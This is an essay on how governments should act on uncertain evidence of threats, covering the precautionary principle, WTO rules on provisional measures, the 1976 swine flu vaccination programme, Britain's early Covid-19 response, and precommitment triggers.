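Shifting the burden of proof doesn't always change the result. Suppose the evidence puts the probability that a new chemical is dangerous at 10 per cent. The chemical stays on sale whether the regulator has to show that it is probably dangerous or the manufacturer has to show that it is probably safe. It comes off the market only if the standard of proof changes too, for example if the manufacturer has to show that the probability of danger is below 1 per cent. The burden matters more when nobody has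 studied the chemical, because whoever bears it must pay for the research or lose.

A natural threat such as a volcano has no manufacturer who could be required to supply evidence, so the governing body usually has to gather it. Its only remaining choice is how much evidence to require before acting.

### Scientific proof and grounds for action

Scientists usually want strong evidence before they accept a new finding, because other researchers will build on it. By convention, they often call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. This limits false discoveries, but not how often a study misses a real effect.

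The threat discussed earlier has a 10 per cent probability and an action threshold of 6.25 per cent. A small study might have a 40 per cent chance of a significant result if the threat is real, and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. A significant result would raise the probability to about 47 per cent, so the threat would still be slightly more likely not to be real. A result that is not significant would lower the probability only to about 6.6 per cent. The body should still respond in that case, because the probability is above the threshold, even though newspapers might report that scientists had found no significant evidence of harm.

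The scientific convention can also be too lenient. A 47 per cent probability may not justify a very harmful response.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* discusses the argument from inductive risk. It holds that accepting a hypothesis always involves judging how much evidence is enough, and that this judgement may depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Critics reply that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. A governing body doesn't have to settle this dispute, because officials can't ignore the practical consequences of errors even if scientists should. Officials should therefore ask scientists for a probability or a range, as well as whether a result is statistically significant.

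American courts have allowed regulators to act on evidence that falls short of scientific agreement. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites a 1980 case about limits on lead in the air. A federal appeals court refused to require the Environmental Protection Agency to show a medical consensus that lead's effects were "clearly harmful to health", because Congress had told the agency to err on the side of caution.

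### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle applies this idea more generally. It developed from German environmental policy in the 1970s and now appears in many treaties and laws, but its versions differ greatly.

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and holds that a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective protection. A government can still decline to act because the threat is minor or the remedy costs too much. *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (Treich, 2000) quotes a French law of 1995 that also requires measures to be proportionate and their cost economically acceptable.

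Sunstein regards the weak version of the precautionary principle as a truism, but a useful one. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain that warming was a problem.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle demand more. The Wingspread Statement, issued by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in 1998, calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A declaration from a European conference on the seas called for stopping an activity if its worst case was serious enough and there was "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told American senators that risky activities should not go ahead until science showed that the damage would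 not occur.

Versions of the precautionary principle also differ in the response they require. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguishes rules that merely permit regulation under uncertainty from rules that require a margin of safety, the best available technology or a complete ban. Economists instead interpret the principle to mean that the prospect of better knowledge justifies more caution now, but Gollier and Treich (2012) find in *Option Value and Precaution* that this interpretation has a weak economic basis.

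### Why strong precaution may forbid every option

Sunstein objects that strong precaution gives no guidance at all. His argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Strong precaution forbids any option that might cause serious harm, even on speculative evidence, unless someone shows that it is safe.
2. Regulation and inaction are both options, and the rule gives no reason to overlook the harm that either might cause.
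3. In the cases people argue about, every option might cause serious harm.
4. Strong precaution therefore forbids every option, including inaction.
5. A rule that forbids every option can't help anyone choose between them.

Sunstein supports the third premise by pointing out that regulation can do harm when it deprives people of benefits or exposes them to other dangers. Long testing protects patients from unsafe drugs, but it also delays drugs that would save lives. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. In 2001 American officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save from five to over a hundred lives annually. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some local water systems and leave people with private wells that contained even more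 arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some of these dangers and neglect others. For example, they tend to feel losses more than missed gains and to assume that nature is benign.

The conclusions follow from the premises, so a defender has to reject a premise. A common reply to the first premise is that precaution should apply only when the evidence of harm passes some minimum. Steel answers that this isn't enough, because the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may pass the same minimum. Others reject the second premise because they think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a government also acts when it regulates, so this reply would count against regulation too.

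In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs rejects the first premise as a caricature. In his view, the strong principle shifts the burden of proof on safety without requiring anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. He says it requires firms to research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This is a good defence of testing new products, but it leaves open what a firm has to show. If the firm must prove complete safety, the contradiction returns. If it must show only that the risk is acceptable given the benefits, the regulator has to compare risks, as Sunstein recommends.

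### When the remedy could also be a catastrophe

Gardiner, Steel and Sunstein himself have each proposed a more limited principle. A plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere is a hard case for all three principles. Suppose that continued warming might be catastrophic, that spraying might disrupt the rains that hundreds of millions of people depend on for food, and that nobody can give a reliable probability for either.

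The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), builds on the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He imagines a choice between one option that brings either $100 or a bullet, and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would have good reason to choose the second. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the conditions under which Gardiner would apply the rule, three of which come from the philosopher John Rawls:

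- The decision-maker can't assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- It cares little about what it might gain by running the risk.
- The options it rejects have outcomes it could hardly accept.
- The threats it considers are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets these conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that much higher energy prices would cause real suffering, so governments can't treat what they would give up as unimportant. Steel objects that the conditions make the choice so easy that many other rules would give the same answer, so they don't show which rule to follow in harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the main environmental cases.

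The spraying plan doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because spraying has an outcome that people could hardly accept, so his principle can't be used to decide whether to spray. If a government applied maximin anyway, it would have to decide whether failed rains were worse than extreme warming, and a small change in how it imagined either disaster could reverse its choice.

Steel treats each version of the precautionary principle as a combination of how strong the evidence is, how serious the harm would be and what response they justify. A precaution passes his consistency test if the version that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. His efficiency test favours the least costly of the precautions that pass. Together these tests define what he means by proportionality, the idea that a response should match the plausibility and severity of the threat.

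Suppose a government adopts the rule that it should prevent any scientifically plausible catastrophe. The rule supports spraying because it could prevent extreme warming, but also opposes it because it could disrupt the rains, so spraying fails the consistency test. Cutting emissions would pass if it posed no plausible risk of catastrophe. The test is useful, but its result can change if the government requires stronger evidence. If scientists had studied warming closely but the effects of spraying hardly at all, only warming might meet the stricter requirement, and spraying would pass because its dangers were poorly understood. And if every effective response failed the test, the government would still face the original threat.

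*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues for precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, because people sometimes underestimate the expected harm of a catastrophic loss, politicians may put off measures whose costs come long before their benefits, and some dangers have no known probability. But *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, "a terrible idea" for most regulation. Sunstein's 2024 paper suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what a governing body would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, a government might reasonably allow it without knowing the odds.

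Spraying could cause a second catastrophe, and Sunstein accepts that remedies with uncertain risks are a serious problem for maximin. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) is more helpful. It proposes that regulators facing irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for the ability to prevent it later. A government could do this by researching spraying and preparing the equipment without using it, provided it could start spraying in time if warming became severe.

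These principles support looking first for a response that can't cause a catastrophe, but they don't settle whether to spray. If no such response exists, a government has to compare the two dangers using whatever it knows about their probabilities. Sunstein thinks regulators usually know something about a risk's probability and can often give a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent.

### Acting provisionally

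A governing body can also act before it has met its usual standard of proof, if it keeps learning. Treich defines a precautionary measure as a prudent and temporary decision that manages a current lack of scientific information. He criticises governments for taking 13 years after the 1974 warning about the ozone layer to agree on significant cuts in CFCs. He accepts that the probability of catastrophe was low in 1974 and that the cuts would probably have cost more than their expected benefits. But he objects that this calculation leaves out irreversible damage and future learning.

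The most developed legal rule for provisional measures is in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement. Members normally have to base import restrictions on a scientific assessment of the risk. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient. In a 1999 dispute over Japanese import rules, the organisation's Appellate Body identified four conditions, all of which a member has to meet:

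- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The member bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
- The member seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- The member reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Japan required exporters to test their treatment against the codling moth separately on each variety of certain fruits. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for the information it needed to determine whether the varieties really differed, or reviewed the rule within a reasonable period. The length of a reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the information is to get. Almost four years had passed since the agreement took effect, and the information would have been relatively easy for Japan to collect.

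In a 2003 case about Japanese restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Scientific uncertainty alone doesn't make evidence insufficient. Japan lost again because there was plenty of evidence about whether apples spread fire blight, a plant disease. But sufficient evidence can become insufficient. In 2008, in a dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body rejected a lower panel's view that this requires a "critical mass" of new evidence.

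Article 5.7 doesn't give governments a general right to act on suspicion. In a 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body said that the article reflects the precautionary principle, but that the principle doesn't override the duty to base other measures on a risk assessment.

The European Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle sets out a similar approach for the European Union. Before using the principle, officials must identify the possible harm and evaluate the science. Their measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones, and officials should examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. They should also review the measures as new data arrives and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, for example by asking a manufacturer to pay for research.

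The communication sets no fixed time limit on a measure, which can remain in force as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept. Protection therefore doesn't end just because research is slow, but a government that likes its measure may have little reason to fund a study that could lead to its repeal. Under the SPS Agreement, an exporting country can challenge a government that neglects this research.

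Both texts allow early action only if research and review continue. Neither requires the same of a government that decides to wait, although waiting on weak evidence can do just as much harm.

### Demands for proof as a way to delay

People who would lose from a regulation can exploit this gap by asking for more evidence indefinitely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a pattern of denial and delay in earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. It quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" about tobacco, a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A 1969 internal memorandum at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson used the words "Doubt is our product" to describe the strategy.

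Fossil-fuel companies and their allies used similar arguments about the climate. Casper and colleagues quote the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute convened a group that drafted a plan for influencing public opinion. The plan defined victory partly as ordinary citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science, and people with that goal would not want a finding that settled the matter.

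An honest scientist could have written Singer's sentence, and an industry can profit from a doubt that is justified. A governing body therefore can't identify stalling from the wording of a request or from who makes it. It can ask the person making the request three questions:

- **Which finding would change the decision?** Someone who wants to learn can describe a result that would persuade them to act and another that would persuade them to drop the matter.
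- **When will the finding arrive?** It has to come while the response can still work, allowing for its lead time.
- **Who answers for waiting?** A named person or body should record the reasons for waiting and the expected losses, and say what will happen if the study is late or inconclusive.

The 1965 demand for "positive evidence" fails the first test unless whoever made it could say what the existing studies lacked. The three-month trial proposed before any rescue of the Christmas Island pipistrelle passes the first test but fails the second, because it would have finished too late. It also does badly on the third, because nobody was clearly accountable for the decision to wait. Both may have been sincere, but a sincere request for evidence can do as much damage as one meant to stall, so the tests are useful whatever the motive.

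Until 2023, the White House's rules for regulatory analysis told American agencies that they could consider deferring a decision as an explicit alternative, and that delay also has costs. But Sunstein notes that an agency without enough information to decide will probably also have too little to calculate the cost of waiting. It can still estimate a range for that cost, or work out how large it would have to be to make waiting a mistake.

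### The case for demanding more

Governing bodies also have good reasons to require strong evidence. A body that acts whenever a probability is just above 6.25 per cent will respond needlessly about fifteen times in sixteen. That may be the right policy on average, but people repeatedly affected by false alarms will not see it that way. If each false alarm also does 30 units of harm through lost trust, on the scale used in the earlier example, the action threshold rises to about 9.6 per cent. It rises further if people who no longer trust the body ignore its next warning.

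Precaution can be harmful. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the Soviet Union evacuated and resettled 400,000 people. Sunstein reports doubts about whether this did their health more good than harm, because relocation may have caused anxiety, depression and suicides.

Low standards of evidence also make it easier for interest groups to turn regulation to their own advantage. Sunstein's example is European farmers who invoke precaution against American competitors, who are far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. An established company may welcome expensive safety tests that a smaller rival can't afford. People who demand action should therefore answer their own version of the three questions: which finding would persuade them to lift the measure, when the governing body will look for it, and who is accountable for the harm the measure does in the meantime.

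These concerns justify demanding stronger evidence for more costly or dangerous measures, but they don't justify a single high standard for everything. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence might support only further research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to tell the public, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. The formula for the action threshold also sets different standards for different measures. For a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, a measure that costs 2 and averts a tenth of the loss is better than doing nothing at any probability above 2 per cent. The response in the earlier example, which costs 50, has a threshold of 6.25 per cent. If it also caused damage of 400, the threshold would rise to 56.25 per cent.

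## Committing by stages: swine flu in 1976 and Covid-19 in 2020

Because cheap measures need less evidence than expensive ones, a governing body can use staged commitment, dividing its response into steps and deciding on each separately. It starts early on steps that have long lead times and that it would regret little if the threat proved false, such as ordering equipment, training staff or expanding laboratories. It delays costly or harmful steps until it has better evidence, provided they would still work by then.

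Regret here means what the body would have saved by leaving a measure out, judged after it learns the truth. A measure is low-regret if that saving is small. Some low-regret measures, such as better surveillance of infectious diseases, would be worth having even if the feared disease never came.

### What staging can save

The response in the earlier example costs 50 and averts 80 per cent of a loss of 1,000. Suppose preparing it costs 10 and delivering it costs the other 40. The body prepares now and delivers only if it learns for certain that the threat is real. At a probability of 10 per cent, the expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × (40 + 200) = 34, compared with 70 for doing everything now and 100 for doing nothing. Preparing is worthwhile at any probability above about 1.3 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for the full response.

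That result assumes the warning comes early enough for delivery to avert the full 80 per cent. In the last column of this table, delivery comes late and averts only 40 per cent.

| Probability of the threat | Do nothing | Do everything now | Prepare, then deliver in time | Prepare, then deliver late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 54 | 15 | 23 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 34 | 74 |
| 20% | 200 | 90 | 58 | 138 |

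The staged plan is the cheapest in every row if delivery is in time, but in no row if delivery is late. At 10 per cent, staging is better than doing everything now only if delivery after the warning averts more than 44 per cent of the loss.

Staging therefore fails when the last step takes too long to be left until after the warning, or when nobody can separate it from the earlier ones. It can also fail because early steps create contracts, promises and expectations, which may lead a governing body to take the later steps whatever the evidence shows. Officials may also mistake preparation for action, or a written plan for preparation, and believe they have reduced a risk when they have only described how they would respond to it.

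### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in four of the cases, including his. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what happened next from official files and interviews.

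The CDC had reasons to worry. Scientists associated a virus of this type with the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. It had since survived only in pigs, so nobody under 50 was likely to have specific antibodies against it. The virus also differed from the current human strain in both of its surface proteins, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. But by early March the known outbreak consisted of one death, 13 sick men and perhaps 500 recruits who had caught the virus without falling ill, all at Fort Dix. Investigators had found no human-to-human spread anywhere else.

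On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met to decide what to recommend. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and would need to order new supplies soon to have enough for the next winter. The members agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a public health specialist at the University of Washington, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

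David Sencer, the CDC's director, had discussed stockpiling with his staff the day before, and they had rejected it. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, and they feared that air travellers would spread the virus across the country before vaccinators could catch up. A colleague also raised a political objection, warning Sencer that if people died in a pandemic, the public would learn that officials had made the vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Once a government has stockpiled a remedy, it may be blamed more for waiting than if it had never prepared, so preparing can add to the pressure to act.

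Sencer finished a memorandum for his superiors on 13 March. It gave them four options:

- do nothing
- make vaccine for everyone, with the government buying part of it, and urge people to get it from their usual providers
- run a vaccination programme through federal and state agencies
- run a similar programme that also used private doctors

He recommended the last of the four options, which would cost $134 million, and called the choice "go or no go". His main argument was that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". None of the options was to make the vaccine, prepare to give it, and wait for another outbreak before giving it.

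The threat sounded more certain as the proposal moved up through the government. Most committee members had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent, although they did not discuss these figures at the meeting. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility". On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

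A White House aide, James Cavanaugh, asked about ordering the vaccine first and choosing how to distribute it later. Someone at the health department told him that the virus would spread too fast for that. The deputy budget director, Paul O'Neill, later explained his thinking: "So why decide twice? Commit now and be done with it." On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists, who all raised their hands in favour of going ahead. He asked for objections and heard none. That afternoon he announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

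### From announcement to suspension

Alexander wrote to Sencer in April, urging him to hold the vaccine until the virus appeared again. By June he had an ally in Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine. The southern hemisphere's flu season was approaching its peak, and nobody had yet found another outbreak. Field trials had also shown that a single dose worked poorly in children, whom Sabin regarded as the main spreaders of flu. Sabin proposed training local volunteers who could vaccinate a neighbourhood within a day or two of a warning.

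The CDC replied that a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two months, but vaccinating the country would take two or three. State officials added that their planning was too far along to start over. Reuel Stallones, a committee member who had begun to share Alexander's doubts, found both arguments compelling, and the majority again voted for mass vaccination.

Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not bottle the vaccine until Congress passed special legislation on liability. Vaccination began on 1 October, about six months after Ford's announcement. Ten days later three elderly people with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after their injections, and nine states suspended their programmes. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine. CDC staff had known that some deaths would follow vaccination by coincidence, but the agency had not prepared the states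 or the press for them.

In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Other reports followed, and on 16 December Ford agreed to suspend the programme. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as any previous American flu campaign. CDC data reviewed over the next month suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times as likely. That implied roughly one case per 105,000 vaccinated people and one death per 2 million, or about 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Outside Fort Dix, the only case of swine flu that season without a direct link to pigs was one in Missouri.

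The suspension also held back the existing vaccine against the Victoria strain of flu, which was already circulating, because the manufacturers had mixed it with the new swine flu vaccine. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the government could not vaccinate people against it without also giving them the swine flu vaccine. The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the combined vaccine in February for people at high risk.

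### One deadline for several decisions

Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that officials decided more than they had to in March. Manufacturers arguably did need an order within two weeks, but the decision whether to inoculate the whole population could have waited. Sencer combined manufacture, planning, surveillance and inoculation in a single proposal, so all four had to meet the deadline that the egg supply set for manufacture. This left his superiors, including the president, only two weeks to consider the hardest part.

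The later delays strengthen this criticism. Inoculation had seemed too urgent for a separate decision, but the government planned to begin it in July and did not start until October. The government therefore had at least three months to learn whether the virus was spreading. A decision in June or September could have used the finding that the virus was not spreading, even in the southern hemisphere's winter.

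Their second criticism is that nobody stated the odds. Ford and Mathews both heard that the probability was "unknown". Ford's advisers also treated whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918 as a single question. If each had a probability of 2 per cent, and severity didn't depend on spread, the chance of both was one in 2,500. If each had a probability of 20 per cent, it was one in 25. Assuming a repeat of 1918 would kill 500,000 Americans, the expected toll was 200 deaths on the first estimate and 20,000 on the second, a difference that matters when deciding on a $135 million programme.

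The experts had resisted giving numbers because they thought it unprofessional to present a personal judgement as if it were science. Neustadt and Fineberg think even a subjective number is useful, because two experts who give different numbers each have to explain why. This seems right, though a minister who hears "2 per cent" may forget that it was a guess.

The third criticism concerns review. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that health officials set points at which to re-evaluate a programme based on very limited evidence. Sencer replied that they had in effect done so in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg answer that a review needs stated assumptions to check. In March nobody had written down the plan's assumptions, which included one dose per person, enough vaccine from each egg, insurance for the manufacturers and no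 useful role for a stockpile. Several failed within months, but officials treated each failure as an obstacle to overcome rather than a possible reason to reconsider. If experts won't give probabilities, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking them Alexander's question: what evidence would change the plan, and what would they do then?

### The case for the decision

The decision could have been right even though no pandemic came. The officials knew that a new virus had spread between people and that most of the population had no immunity to it. In 1957 and 1968 the country had failed to get vaccine to people ahead of a pandemic, and this time it had a chance to do so. Stallones summed up the committee's view: "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice." Ford said he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution".

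The arithmetic partly supports this defence. Even on the lowest estimate, the average of 200 deaths from a repeat of 1918 is ten times the number implied by the measured risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and a milder pandemic would also have killed people. The vaccine could not have prevented all of those deaths, and on that estimate the programme would have cost at least $675,000 per death prevented. But a government that valued lives highly could reasonably have preferred the programme to doing nothing.

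The programme is harder to defend against Alexander's alternative, which would have kept the vaccine ready and spared healthy people the side effects if the virus never returned. The comparison depends on how fast vaccinators could have worked after a second outbreak. Some sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that in a real emergency they could have planned and vaccinated within two months. Their claim is untested, and the programme's actual pace gives some reason to doubt it. In a good week in mid-November, the programme vaccinated 6.4 million people. At that rate, vaccinating 200 million would have taken about seven months.

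If the disease had been visibly spreading, vaccinators would probably have worked faster and people would probably have come forward more readily. The CDC's study assumed that emergency clinics would close one day a week and did not consider training staff in advance, as the army trains reservists. Alexander pointed out that a late start could still reduce later waves, even if it missed the first. Britain chose a smaller response at the time, with vaccine for high-risk groups and a small stockpile. So the stockpile option deserved serious examination in March, though nobody can be sure it would have worked.

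Alexander raised the central point against mass vaccination before anyone knew the outcome, though hindsight may have made the case look clearer in 1978 than it was in 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg also accept that if governments had waited and the virus had been a killer, someone would have had to die before they knew it, because no laboratory test could predict how deadly a strain would be.

### Covid-19 in Britain

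The British government faced a real pandemic in 2020 and made nearly the opposite mistake. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported in November 2025 on the decisions of the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response as "too little, too late".

British officials were discussing the threat by late January 2020. Documents in evidence at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry include minutes of a precautionary meeting of the government's scientific advisers on 22 January and a 28 January email about possible scenarios involving Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. The inquiry's records also list a presentation on preparedness from 24 January and a statement from the government's modelling group on 3 February about measures to delay an outbreak. According to Hallett's *Module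 2 Report*, in the worst case that advisers considered, 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus.

One early step did go ahead. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 21 November 2023* (2023), Whitty says that the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which he also ran, began planning in late January to fund research on the new disease. This was a typical low-regret measure, since studies take time to set up and a government loses little if they prove unnecessary.

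Other preparation lagged. The country had little testing capacity and no adequate surveillance system, so ministers did not realise how far the virus was spreading. Hallett calls February "a lost month". The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, reports that neither the cabinet nor COBRA, the government's emergency committee, met during the school holiday that month, and that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair COBRA until 2 March.

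Part of the explanation is that ministers and many others in government believed the country was well prepared for a pandemic. The health department had given what the Inquiry calls misleading assurances. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes and delayed lockdown*, by lawyers for bereaved families, quotes the finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Downing Street his department was managing the crisis effectively. A minister can check such a claim by asking, for example, how many tests laboratories can process this week and how many they will be able to process next month.

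By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated, and that the plan to slow the spread could leave hospitals overwhelmed. Johnson and his advisers worked on a new strategy that weekend. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact and to isolate themselves if they or someone in their household had symptoms. A week later it ordered a lockdown.

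This was a staged response of a kind, with advice first and compulsion second, but it failed because the first stage came too late. Mild restrictions slow an epidemic less than severe ones, so a government that hopes to manage with mild ones has to start while cases are still few. The Inquiry concludes that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It also rejects the claim that the lockdown was wrong, because by 23 March the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life.

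### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry reports modelling in which locking down one week earlier, on 16 March, would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July 2020. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* puts the reduction at 48 per cent. Together, these figures imply about 48,000 actual deaths in the first wave and about 25,000 with the earlier lockdown.

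The report's summary gives the result of the modelling but not its workings, though the general method for such estimates is well established. Researchers fit a model of transmission to records such as hospital admissions and deaths, then rerun it with a different date for when people reduced their contacts and compare the two totals. A week can matter so much because each infected person infects others. If infections double in a week, measures that start a week later have to bring down an epidemic twice the size.

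Uddin reports in *Covid inquiry latest* that Michael Gove, a cabinet minister during the pandemic, warned against "oversimplifying" the findings and that Nadine Dorries, a former health minister, called the report "sensationalist". Neither remark identifies an error in the calculation.

An estimate like this has weaknesses. It depends on how people would have behaved if the government had ordered them to stay at home a week earlier, when fewer had died and the danger was less visible. Many people may also have been cutting their contacts before the order, and a model that attributes that change to the lockdown will exaggerate the effect of moving its date. The count stops on 1 July, so a death that an earlier lockdown only postponed until the autumn would be counted as avoided. A death count also leaves out the harm that lockdowns do to schooling, work and mental health.

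These are reasons to treat 23,000 as a rough figure, but the conclusion that delay was harmful still holds, because any plausible model of a fast-growing epidemic will show large losses from waiting. The figure measures the effect of a one-week delay in the final and most drastic step, though it is often misread as an estimate of what the country lost by failing to prepare in February. That loss could be larger, since better testing might have revealed the spread sooner and made milder measures sufficient, but the summary includes no estimate of it.

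### Later decisions

The governments had more chances to get the order right in the autumn of 2020. In England, ministers imposed weak restrictions despite warnings. The Inquiry finds that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened or possibly avoided the national lockdown that began on 5 November. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures, cases grew more slowly, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

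After the Delta variant emerged in March 2021, all four governments postponed planned relaxations so that more people could be vaccinated first. This is staged commitment in reverse, where a government can keep a burdensome measure a little longer while a better one takes effect, then lift it as the evidence improves.

The Inquiry is more critical of the risks that governments took later that year. It says the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well or the Omicron variant had been as severe as earlier ones. Omicron was milder, but more than 30,000 people died with Covid-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

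### Comparing the two decisions

In 1976 American officials treated the decision to prepare for swine flu as a decision to act. In early 2020 British ministers, who had not yet decided to act against Covid-19, also put off preparing for it. Both governments would have done better to decide on cheap early steps, such as ordering vaccine or expanding laboratories, separately from the harsher step of vaccinating a healthy population or closing a country.

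How long the harsher step can wait depends on the threat. The Fort Dix outbreak came near the end of the northern flu season, so the United States could expect a quieter summer in which to watch for the virus. Britain had no such pause with Covid-19. Sencer's fear that a virus could spread faster than the response was probably too strong for 1976, but it describes March 2020 rather well. A government that applied Alexander's advice in 2020 by waiting for a clear outbreak at home before restricting contact would have waited too long.

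Surveillance makes the biggest difference. The Americans had laboratories and health departments looking for swine flu, so each month without a case was evidence that the virus was not spreading. They also built a better system for monitoring the vaccination programme, which allowed them to confirm the vaccine's link with Guillain-Barré syndrome. Britain tested so few people in early 2020 that a low case count was weak evidence of safety. A body that plans to delay its costliest step therefore has to pay for surveillance first, or it will not know when to take that step.

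A staged plan also has to keep the early steps from deciding the later ones. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine and planned the whole campaign in March, while making the start of inoculation depend on a second outbreak of a stated size. Officials with vaccine in storage would then have had a public reason to wait, and a commitment to start inoculating at once if the virus came back.

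## Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a stated response. In 1976, for example, officials could have made a second swine flu outbreak of a stated size the trigger for mass vaccination. Agreeing on a trigger spares officials an argument during an emergency. It can also stop them from abandoning a plan they thought was right when they made it.

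### Why a body might bind itself

In the earlier example, a response costs 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of averting a loss of 800, so its expected benefit is 80. Officials planning a year ahead would decide to respond. But when the time comes, the cost is immediate and the benefit is still in the future. If they give immediate costs double weight, the response seems to cost 100. They then put it off even though they have learned nothing new, which economists call time inconsistency.

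Martimort and Guillouet argue in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (2020) that a body can face this problem without being short-sighted in that way. In their model, a decision-maker chooses at each moment how much to use a risky technology. Each use adds to a stock, and an irreversible catastrophe becomes more likely once the stock passes an unknown tipping point. If the decision-maker can tell when the stock passes that point, it has no reason to depart from its original plan, and a legal limit would only do harm.

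If the decision-maker can't tell whether the stock has passed the tipping point, it at first plans to hold back later. But as the stock grows, the decision-maker becomes less confident of surviving to enjoy future benefits, so it grows more impatient and uses the technology more than it had planned.

Martimort and Guillouet treat the precautionary principle as a cap on activity that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. Their example is a 2017 Swiss vote to ban genetically modified crops for four years. In the model, a cap is useful if the tipping point is unlikely to come early, because the decision-maker would otherwise feel safe and set activity too high at the start. But the decision-maker can't adjust a fixed cap in response to what it learns in the meantime. Austria, for example, banned nuclear power in 1978, arguably before greenhouse gases had become a strong concern there.

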